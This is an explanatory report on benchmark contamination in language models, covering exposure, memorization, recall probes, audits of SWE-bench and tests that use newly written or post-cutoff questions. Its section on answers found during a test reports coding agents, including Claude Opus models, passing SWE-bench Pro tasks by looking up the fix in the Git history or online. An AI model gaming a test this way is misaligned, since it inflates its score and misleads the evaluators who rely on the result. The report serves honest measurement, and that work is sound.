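# What access external evaluators need to tell genuine capability from memorization

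## How exposure, memorization and capability differ

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text from a very large collection of examples. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, on subjects such as grade-school arithmetic, programming or graduate-level science. A benchmark score fairly represents how well a model handles questions of that kind only if the questions are new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when the training data includes much of the public web.

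In machine learning, whoever designed a test once usually fixed the training set too and kept the two apart. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while other people write the tests and often publish them. External evaluators, who test models they did not build, therefore cannot measure train-test overlap (the share of test items that appear in the training data) for most models.

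Exposure means that a test question, its answer or a close variant was in the model's training data. Exposure becomes contamination when it affects the score, which then no longer measures only what the test was designed to measure. Memorization means that the model has stored specific training text or answers and can draw on them, word for word or in substance. Score inflation is the part of a score that would be missing if the developer had trained the same model without the exposed items.

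### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through scraping. Developers gather training text by downloading web pages in bulk, and those pages can include questions that benchmark authors have posted on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and datasets.

A model can also be trained on a test's source material without seeing the test itself. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, takes its passages from Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on. Keeping some of SQuAD's questions secret does not prevent this exposure, because the passages that contain the answers are public.

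Evaluators can also expose test questions themselves. Testing a model requires sending it the questions, so a company that trains on its users' conversations then has them, sometimes with the answers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that used the models behind ChatGPT during its first year. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the web interface, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. By the paper's count, they submitted about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets this way. OpenAI could have trained on these samples, but nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

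Careful evaluators are now less likely to leak test questions into training data by submitting them to a model. OpenAI states that since March 1, 2023 it has not trained on data that customers send through its API, the interface that other programs use to call the model, unless they opt in. Users of the consumer version of ChatGPT have to opt out instead, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Terms can also differ between free and paid access. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company may use whatever people submit through the unpaid service to develop its products and machine learning.

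Test questions can also enter a model's data in post-training, the training that follows the first large pass over text and includes example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning (in which the model tries tasks and a reward strengthens what worked). This can happen even though developers assemble these datasets more deliberately than a web crawl. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, which the research institute Ai2 publishes. The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported results. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

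The same search also found a subtler kind of exposure, the semantic duplicate, which is a training item that poses the same task as a test item in different words. Learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of their test problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. These duplicates can arise without copying. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have written many times. Filters that look for matching strings miss nearly all semantic duplicates; the best single method the team tried removed 6.5% of those for CodeForces. Synthetic data probably adds more, because developers now use models to write training text, some of which deliberately rewords existing text. Spiesberger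 and colleagues therefore expect private training sets to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo's.

### Presence, recall, inflation and generalization

When somebody says that a model "has seen the test", they may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. It helps to ask four questions separately:

- Presence: was the item in the training data?
- Recall: can the model reproduce it?
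- Inflation: how much did exposure raise the score?
- Generalization: would the model do as well on new tasks of the same kind?

An item can be in the training data and leave hardly any trace, because models forget. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an earlier Ai2 model, on the questions of four benchmarks, repeating each question four times. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After the team continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. A much smaller model lost all benefit from questions it had seen 144 times after training on about 12.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of fresh text.

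The fresh text matters, because when the team trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage settled above zero. Timing seems to matter as well. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment on a model from the OLMo-2 family, with the copies scattered through the training run. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by only about one point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19. Test items in post-training data come near the end of training, so the model presumably has less chance to forget them as it trains on later text.

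More surprisingly, a model can reproduce a text word for word without having trained on an exact copy. In another part of the same study, Bordt and Pawelczyk gave the model the beginnings of texts chosen to test this, and it completed 74.4% of them word for word, although none had appeared in that form in its training data. The figure doesn't estimate how often this happens with ordinary text, but an evaluator who took each completion as proof that the training data contained an exact copy would have been wrong every time.

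In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four base models (models before post-training) keep generating text after answering a test question and checked whether they wrote out other questions from the same test. All four, including two that reproduced little of most other benchmarks, produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having memorized it. The team also notes that a model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the test.

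Showing that a model can recall an item also doesn't show that it needed recall to answer it. One of the four, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the correct final answers, which is about as strong as evidence of exposure gets. When Qin and colleagues recomputed the model's score with every reproduced item marked wrong, it fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. That 74-point drop doesn't measure how much memorization inflated the score, because the model could presumably have solved many of these problems unaided, and the recomputed score counts all of those as failures. Nor is 17.2% a strict lower bound on what the model would score without memorization, since it may include memorized items that the probe missed.

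Generalization is a matter of degree. At one extreme, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores jumped to the ceiling at around 100 copies. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero. The models had at most 344 million parameters, far too few to do competition mathematics, so their scores came entirely from memory.

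Exposure can improve larger models' accuracy even on questions they have not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the questions of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the unseen half. On TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model got better at MuSR without getting better at the skill MuSR is supposed to measure. Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on TrueDetective before the training, which weakens the comparison. In a related experiment, the improvement did carry over to a different benchmark. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. A claim that a model generalizes to "new tasks of the same kind" therefore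 has to specify which tasks, because new items written in the same way as the originals are an easier test than a different benchmark of the same skill.

### From exposure to inflation

A little algebra shows how presence and inflation are connected. Let a be the share of the benchmark's items that are exposed, c the accuracy the model would have without exposure, and s its accuracy on the exposed items. The score S is then

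S = (1 − a)c + a·s

and the inflation is S − c, which works out as a(s − c).

If a benchmark has 500 questions, with a = 0.2, c = 0.70 and s = 0.95, the model gets 280 of the 400 unexposed questions right and 95 of the 100 exposed ones. Its score is 375 out of 500, or 75%. Without exposure it would have got 350 right, or 70%, so exposure inflates the score by 5 percentage points.

The inflation in a benchmark score is the share of questions the model was exposed to (a) multiplied by the gap between its accuracy on those questions (s) and the accuracy it would have had without exposure (c), so knowing a alone is not enough to calculate it. Bordt and colleagues measured that gap in a model with 774 million parameters. It correctly answered 49.2% of held-out questions, 64.8% of those it had seen four times and 96.1% of those it had seen 144 times. If a fifth of a benchmark were exposed, the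 inflation would be 3.1 points with four copies of each exposed question and 9.4 points with 144.

Exposure and higher scores are also only loosely linked in real models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers flagged 52% of the Natural Questions benchmark as contaminated but estimated virtually no effect on the score, whereas for PiQA and HellaSwag both the flagged share and the estimated gain were high. Either exposure did not help with the Natural Questions items or the matching method flagged items that had not been exposed, and we cannot determine which from these two figures. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier comparison of more than 20 models, found no consistent advantage on the contaminated part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

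An evaluator who has only the score can infer even less. A score of 75% fits the example above, but also a model with no exposure and an accuracy of 0.75, or one with half the benchmark exposed, c = 0.55 and s = 0.95. In the last case, the score is inflated by 20 points.

The formula treats exposed and unexposed items as equally hard, but often they won't be. Among the CodeForces problems, for instance, the easier ones were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo's data. Suppose the 100 exposed questions in the example were easy, and the model would have got 85 of them right without exposure. Exposure then added 10 correct answers, which is 2 points, but the formula still gives 5.

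The same weakness affects the most common practical estimate. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define the "estimated performance gain" as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items that look clean. In the example, the gain is 75 − 70 = 5 points, whether or not exposure caused the difference. They call such estimates correlational for this reason. Measuring the causal effect of exposure requires training a model once with the test items and once without them, which is very expensive for a large model.

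A further assumption is that exposure to one item does not improve scores on the others, and it failed in the MuSR experiment. After training, the exposed and unexposed halves differed by 0.6 points, so comparing the whole benchmark with its unexposed half would give an inflation of 0.3 points, when the score had actually risen by more than 20 points from its starting level. When training on some items also improves scores on the rest, the unexposed items no longer show what the model would have scored without exposure.

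### Levels of access

How well an evaluator can answer any of the four questions depends on what the developer lets them see. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides access to the model into black-box (text output only), gray-box (text output and token probabilities) and white-box (the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model). It separately classifies the training data as open or closed. Access to the data also comes in degrees.

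| Access | What the evaluator gets | Access to |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | The model's written output | Model |
| Token probabilities and weights | The probability of each next word or word fragment; with weights, a copy of the model to run and retrain | Model |
| Developer reports | The developer's own figures, such as train-test overlap | Data, at second hand |
| Manifests | A list or summary of data sources, without the text | Data |
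| Index queries | Whether, and how often, a string occurs in the training text | Data |
| Full data | The training text itself, from every stage of training | Data |

Access to the model and access to its training data are separate, so the table doesn't rank access on a single scale. Spiesberger and colleagues also worked with Alibaba's Qwen models. They had the weights and could retrain the models freely, but they couldn't look up what Alibaba had trained them on. A developer could equally let an auditor search its training text without handing over the weights. The auditor could then estimate *a* for any benchmark, but would learn nothing about *s* until somebody ran the test.

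## Testing whether a model can recall test questions

An evaluator who sees only a model's text answers can still ask the model to write out part of the test. If it produces wording that it could hardly have guessed, that wording was probably in its training data. This can be difficult to judge because capable models guess well.

### Completions, hidden options and canary strings

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave models the first part of a dataset item and asked for the rest, using two prompts. One named the dataset and the split (its training, validation or test portion) and asked for the exact wording. The other named neither and asked only for a fitting continuation. One item from WNLI, a benchmark about what pronouns refer to, begins with a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 continued with "The cat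 waited at the top", matching the item exactly. Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat being at the top of the tree.

"Time Travel in LLMs" tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could complete ten items from each of 14 splits, covering seven datasets. Under the paper's best rule, a split counts as contaminated if GPT-4, as judge, finds one exact match or two near matches among the ten completions. The judge agreed with two human experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from WNLI and from the news datasets AG News and XSum.

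GPT-4's agreement with the experts shows only that it can spot a match about as well as a person can, because the experts applied the same rule to the same completions and had no access to OpenAI's training data. In a second, more useful experiment, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and afterwards it reproduced at least one item from each.

As with WinoGrande, a model could complete the WNLI example without having memorized it, because a model that knows the format needs only to replace "It" with "The cat". Naming the dataset might help by reminding the model of the format. The two prompts differ in more than the dataset's name, since only one requires the exact wording.

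Wrong answers are harder to deduce than correct ones. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one wrong option in a multiple-choice question, told the model which option was correct and asked it to fill in the missing text. They first removed questions with yes-no or mathematical options and questions whose options resembled each other. On the academic benchmark MMLU, ChatGPT restored 52% of the hidden options exactly and GPT-4 restored 57%. Neither model got above 12% on any of the five other benchmarks. After they trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, it restored nearly all the hidden options.

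Deng and colleagues had no figure for how often a model restores an option it cannot have seen. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing one in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They generated 1,854 new questions on machine learning and finance and tried option guessing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models restored far fewer options than on three existing benchmarks, but still restored a small percentage. The researchers suspect that the options sometimes follow a pattern, as a series of numbers might.

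Their design may make guessing easier than usual because it kept only short, numerical or mathematical options, many of which Deng and colleagues would have excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the questions, so it may have been good at predicting its own wrong answers. A fair baseline would use new questions in the same format as the benchmark, written by someone other than the model being tested.

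A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark authors place in their test files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. Being good at the task doesn't help a model guess an arbitrary string, so a model that writes one out has almost certainly seen it somewhere. But Zhang and colleagues point out that many tests have no canary, that people copying the questions can easily remove it, and that the raw sources behind a test never contained it. Web pages can also quote the string without any of the questions, so a model that learned it from one of those pages would raise a false alarm.

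Even if a developer removes every file that contains a canary string, unmarked copies of the same questions may remain in the training data. The resulting model could then recall the answers without being able to reproduce the string.

### Two very different rates for MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied web search and recall probes to the same 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They searched the web for the start of each question using Tavily, and flagged the question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions this way.

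In the probes, six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B) had to restore a missing wrong option and, separately, a missing word from the question. A question was flagged if the model restored the word exactly or produced at least half the words of the option. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions.

| What the model restored | Average of six models | DeepSeek-R1 |
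|---|---|---|
| Wrong option, exactly | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Wrong option, at least half the words | 45.8% | 76.6% |
| Missing word, exactly | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Flagged by either probe | 72.5% | 76.6% |

The evidence doesn't support Reddy and Karmakar's conclusion that the models have memorized the vast majority of the questions. They compare the missing-word results with a baseline of 0.002%, the chance of picking the right word at random from a whole vocabulary, but a model can use context to guess the word. If a question asks about the 1919 Treaty of ____, a model needs only some history to supply "Versailles". Half of an option's words can also be easy to get when the other options share its phrasing, and the study describes no filter for such cases. Reddy and Karmakar also didn't try the probes on new questions, so we don't know how much of the 72.5% is guesswork. The 14.2% for exact options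 is harder to attribute to guessing, though it also lacks a baseline.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like a measurement error. It restored none of the 513 missing words, while the other five models restored between 50% and 62%. Reddy and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization", meaning that the model stored the content of the questions without the wording. A simpler possibility is that the scoring compared R1's whole response, including its reasoning, with the target text. A long response would often contain half the words of an option but never match it exactly. In another experiment, R1 answered only 29.2% of MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. This also suggests that something went wrong in reading its answers.

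The web search measures whether a question is online now, not whether a developer trained on it. Its results also depend on details of the method. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares several search engines and ways of judging their results. With the Tavily search engine, accuracy was 52% with a simple judge, 58% with GPT-5 as judge and 97% with an "oracle" judge. So neither 13.8% nor 72.5% is a good estimate of how much of MMLU was in the models' training data.

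### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has been one of the most widely used tests of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real problem in an open-source Python project, along with the code from before programmers fixed it. The model writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model cannot see. The original human fix, known as the gold patch, is public, as is much of the discussion around it.

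In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and models had seen some of the solutions. To investigate the second problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI chose these three because it wanted to exclude reasoning models.

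For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the problem description, the gold patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal what it knew. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply, and could adjust its approach after each response. A judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information each response contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For every strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't told the target too much. OpenAI staff then manually reviewed the strong examples they published.

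The most convincing example comes from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 wrote a prompt requesting the word-for-word description and gold patch of a task from the web framework Django. The prompt included the task's ID, django__django-11099, but no clue about its content. Gemini's response stated that two of Django's username checks accept a name with a line break at the end because their search patterns end with `$` instead of `\Z`. The response also included a patch that changed both patterns, with the correct file and line numbers. Its summary line differed slightly from the original, but the code changes were the same. A programmer could not have worked this out from the ID alone.

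The other two published transcripts are weaker evidence of recall. GPT-5 told GPT-5.2 that part of the description was about not making "a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 proposed that the login function stop early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI describes this answer as the exact gold patch. The new condition is identical, but GPT-5.2 put it in a different place, before the code that looks for a username under another field name, so its version would reject some valid logins that the real fix accepts. A competent programmer with a general knowledge of Django might well have written the same condition from the hint.

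GPT-5 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy and asked for the code involved. Claude exactly quoted a two-line comment and the code beneath it, which must have come from memory. The gold patch deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any model that attempts the task is given them. The match shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude had seen the solution.

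The audit shows that at least Gemini had been exposed to some tasks, though possibly through Django's own public records, since the number in the ID is that of the original code submission. OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce a gold patch or specific wording "for certain tasks", but doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks produced a strong result for each model. A count would also need a comparison with tasks too new for the models to have seen, because 15 adaptive attempts give a model more chances to guess as well as to remember.

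The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead, and no model produced a complete gold patch. That may mean models had less exposure to it, but its patches are also longer. The average SWE-bench Pro solution has roughly 130 lines, according to figures in *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk about a competing benchmark. The gold patches in OpenAI's three transcripts add or delete between two and seven lines each. Even a model that had trained equally on both benchmarks would be less likely to reproduce a 130-line patch without a mistake.

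### What reasoning traces add

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified proved useful for studying recall. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed, and the engineers found serious problems in 59.4%. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that passes such a test has either made a lucky guess or has information about the real fix. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

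OpenAI could see a likely reason in GPT-5.2's reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. The tests for one Django task required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its trace that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

A recall probe shows only that a model can produce a fact when asked. Here the model brought up the fact unprompted while solving the task, and the tests depended on it, so the trace is better evidence that exposure affected the result. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had trained on SWE-bench itself, because OpenAI attributes the knowledge to Django's release notes, which any Django programmer might have read. Knowing a library's later versions is useful in ordinary programming, but it undermines a test meant to start from an earlier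 version.

The absence of such a remark is weak evidence against memorization, since a model can use memorized material without mentioning its source. Outside evaluators may also be unable to check for such remarks, because developers often withhold the full trace or provide only a summary.

### Answers found during the test

A coding agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) may also pass without having memorized anything, by finding the answer during the test. Programmers normally keep a project's past versions in a system called Git. If the test asks the agent to fix a bug and the test environment includes versions from after the bug was fixed, the agent can look up the fix.

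In May 2026, Datacurve, a company that builds training data and runs the DeepSWE benchmark, found that some models passed SWE-bench Pro tasks by reading the fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each did this in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* and VentureBeat. ProPakistani adds that such runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models did it about 1% of the time, and Datacurve never saw GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 do it.

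Shi, a founding engineer at Datacurve, gives the same 25% and 18% in his talk, but describes them as the share of runs in which the models tried to recover the fix. The figures make more sense as shares of passes. If 12% of all runs were lookups and those lookups made up 25% of the passes, then Opus 4.6 passed about 48% of its runs, which is not far from the 53.4% that Anthropic reported on SWE-bench Pro.

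Datacurve has an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark, although it has published its agents' runs for others to inspect. There is also independent evidence that the loophole is real. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that agents searched the project history and downloaded corrected code from the internet, but it gives no rates. The Center now hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, and warns that stronger models may find ways around these measures. On the older benchmark, the research group Epoch AI deletes all history from after the original problem report and allows no network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

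Even with a developer's entire training data, an auditor could not detect that an agent looked up answers during a test, because those answers need not be in the training data. An evaluator can find evidence of lookups in the log of commands that the agent ran, and can also repeat the test with the history and network removed. If the score falls, lookups were probably inflating it, but the remaining score may still partly reflect memorization.

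### Why failure to recall does not show absence

A successful probe is much more informative than a failed one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a particular question, and that the probe succeeds for 30% of questions the model has seen and 2% of those it hasn't. A success raises that chance to 94%, while a failure lowers it only to 42%.

These success rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to determine. Golchin and Surdeanu checked their method by training a finished model on the test items and probing it immediately afterwards, as did Deng and colleagues. Memorization is easiest to detect under those conditions. A model that saw a question once, early in a long training run, may have forgotten the wording, and one that trained only on a semantic duplicate never saw the exact text.

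Some models fail these tests because they won't or can't follow the instructions. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried an earlier method, which asks a model to list the first items of a dataset, GPT-4 did not produce them for any of the 14 splits. They attributed this to filters against reproducing copyrighted text. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer could also train a model not to reveal its training data, which would defeat these tests. Deng and colleagues found that most of the additional open models they tried kept giving the correct answer when asked for the missing wrong one. The same error might explain why Llama 2-13B restored none of the hidden MMLU options, so that result is weak evidence that the model had not seen them.

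Small samples can also miss memorization. If a model can recall 5% of a split, ten randomly chosen items have a 60% chance of including none that it can recall. Even if the model recalls none of the ten, it might be able to recall as much as a quarter of the split (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Researchers still sometimes need models they can treat as uncontaminated. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a search for uncontaminated pairs of models and benchmarks, using option guessing and two tests based on token probabilities. Using several tests catches more cases than option guessing alone would, but a contaminated pair can still pass them all if the exposure had too small an effect for any of them to detect.

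## Comparing scores on familiar and new questions

Recall probes can show that a model has stored part of a test, but not how much this raised its score. To estimate that, an evaluator can give the model similar questions it hasn't seen and compare the two scores. This takes only ordinary API access and new questions. The evaluator doesn't need to know which test items were in the training data, because accuracy on the new questions is used to estimate c, the accuracy the model would have had on the original test without exposure.

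How well it stands in depends on how closely the two sets match. If S is the score on the original test and n the score on the new one, then

S − n = (S − c) + (c − n)

The term S − c is the inflation. The term c − n is the gap that would exist without exposure, because the new questions are harder or because their wording gives the model trouble. In the earlier example, a score of 75% included 5 points of inflation. If the model gets 65% on a new set, the gap is 10 points, and 5 of those points are not due to exposure.

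The comparison can also miss inflation, because exposure sometimes raises scores on unseen questions too, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR.

### A newly written twin of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems that mirrors GSM8K. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Human writers, working without language models, looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,419 passed. The team later dropped others so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, since models do worse with large numbers.

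They then used human annotators to check whether the two tests matched. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set with four GSM8K problems, and they succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 annotators had 15 minutes for each test and solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The team also found little difference between the two tests in the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K. But these models solve so few word problems that they could hardly have shown a difference.

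The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both. For a model with 80% accuracy, chance can produce a gap of about 3 points between tests of this size, so an 8-point drop is much stronger evidence of memorization than a 2-point one. A model whose score drops may still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

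These results describe only models from the first half of 2024. The team committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so a newer model may have trained on both sets.

### Changing the names and numbers

It is cheaper to alter existing questions than to write new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. They ran 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Some of the results, in percent:

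| Model | 100 original questions | 5,000 variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | −7.9 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 74.0 | −6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | −5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | +1.5 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions may have been in the training data. They also conclude much more broadly that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. They write that every model does worse on variants of the questions, but o1-mini did better. The largest drop they report, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, may come from a copying error. The chat version of that model scored only 33.0% on the originals, but its score and spread on the variants are exactly the same as Gemma-7b's.

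One hundred questions is also a small sample. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than that suggests because both sets use the same templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test. They concede that the drops would not be significant under a test that allows for error in both scores.

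Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that accounts for the shared templates. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the significance in four of the eight cases. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7b were the only two models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

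The 12 non-significant results don't rule out inflated scores for those models, because a study with 100 templates could easily miss inflation of a few points. The study also covers only small models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't apply its results to current frontier models.

The results also depend on what evaluators change. If they change only the names, a model that memorized the final answer will still get it right. Changing the numbers makes the memorized answer wrong, but it can also make the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. This lowered o1-preview's accuracy to 77.4%. Models often subtracted the small kiwis, which is a real weakness but is little help in judging whether their original scores were inflated.

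### Questions from before and after the cutoff

A training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends, according to its developer. Questions published after that date should be new to the model, so evaluators don't have to write new versions of old questions. In March 2023, Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. The difference is too large to be luck, but the recent problems might have been harder for GPT-4 for some reason other than being new.

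Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up by testing GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub. Among the older problems, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions, even after the researchers controlled for Codeforces' difficulty ratings. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. Among the newer problems, the count made no difference.

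The GitHub result is better evidence of exposure than a fall in accuracy would be. If newer problems were just harder, GPT-4 should still have done better on the ones mentioned more often on GitHub. Other explanations remain possible because newer problems have had less time to accumulate mentions, and the test inputs became longer after the cutoff.

Comparing sites or programming languages can also help to rule out a general rise in difficulty. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a collection of dated programming problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell after its cutoff mainly on problems from one site, LeetCode. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested the same model in four programming languages. After the cutoff, its pass rate fell from 52.0% to 32.8% in Java and also fell in Scala. It stayed level in OCaml and Haskell, but it was already low in those two languages and so had less room to fall.

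Studies of newer models give mixed results:

- *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast events that had since happened. Accuracy was higher for events from before the model's cutoff, by 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and by 26 for Claude Sonnet.
- *WorldReasoner* (2026) removed forecasting questions that were already open before the model's cutoff. In one period, this lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 52.7%.
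- *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, compared tasks within bands of difficulty. GPT-5 scored 61.8 before its cutoff and 61.6 after it on easy tasks, 38.6 and 31.7 on medium ones, and 18.2 and 22.5 on hard ones. With only 40 tasks in total, these differences could be noise.
- *ORQA* (2026) tested professional knowledge, and 14 of its 15 models did at least as well on questions with sources from after their cutoff. GPT-5.4 had only three such questions.

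Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain why neither a drop in scores on newer questions nor the lack of one shows whether a model has memorized answers. They gave five leading models forecasting questions about events decided at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so none of the models could have read the outcomes if the cutoffs are right. Yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Models have more information about the period close to their cutoff, and that information goes out of date, so their forecasts get worse for later events even if they have memorized no outcomes.

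Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator cannot separate this effect from exposure using the scores alone. Without further assumptions, the same scores are consistent with any amount of inflation from zero to the maximum the scoring scale allows. Collecting more questions doesn't narrow this range, so the evaluator needs other information.

Evaluators can look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff, because background knowledge should fade gradually, whereas exposure to outcomes should stop at that date. They can also compare the model with a control model whose training data included none of the questions. Suppose the tested model's accuracy drops by 12 points across its cutoff, and the control's drops by 9 points on the same questions. If the two models' background knowledge fades in the same way, exposure accounts for the other 3 points.

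The control needs enough knowledge of recent events for its performance to decline similarly to the tested model's. Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation in any of five models when they used GPT-5 as the control. With the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, their estimate of inflation rose for one model, Qwen3.5-35B.

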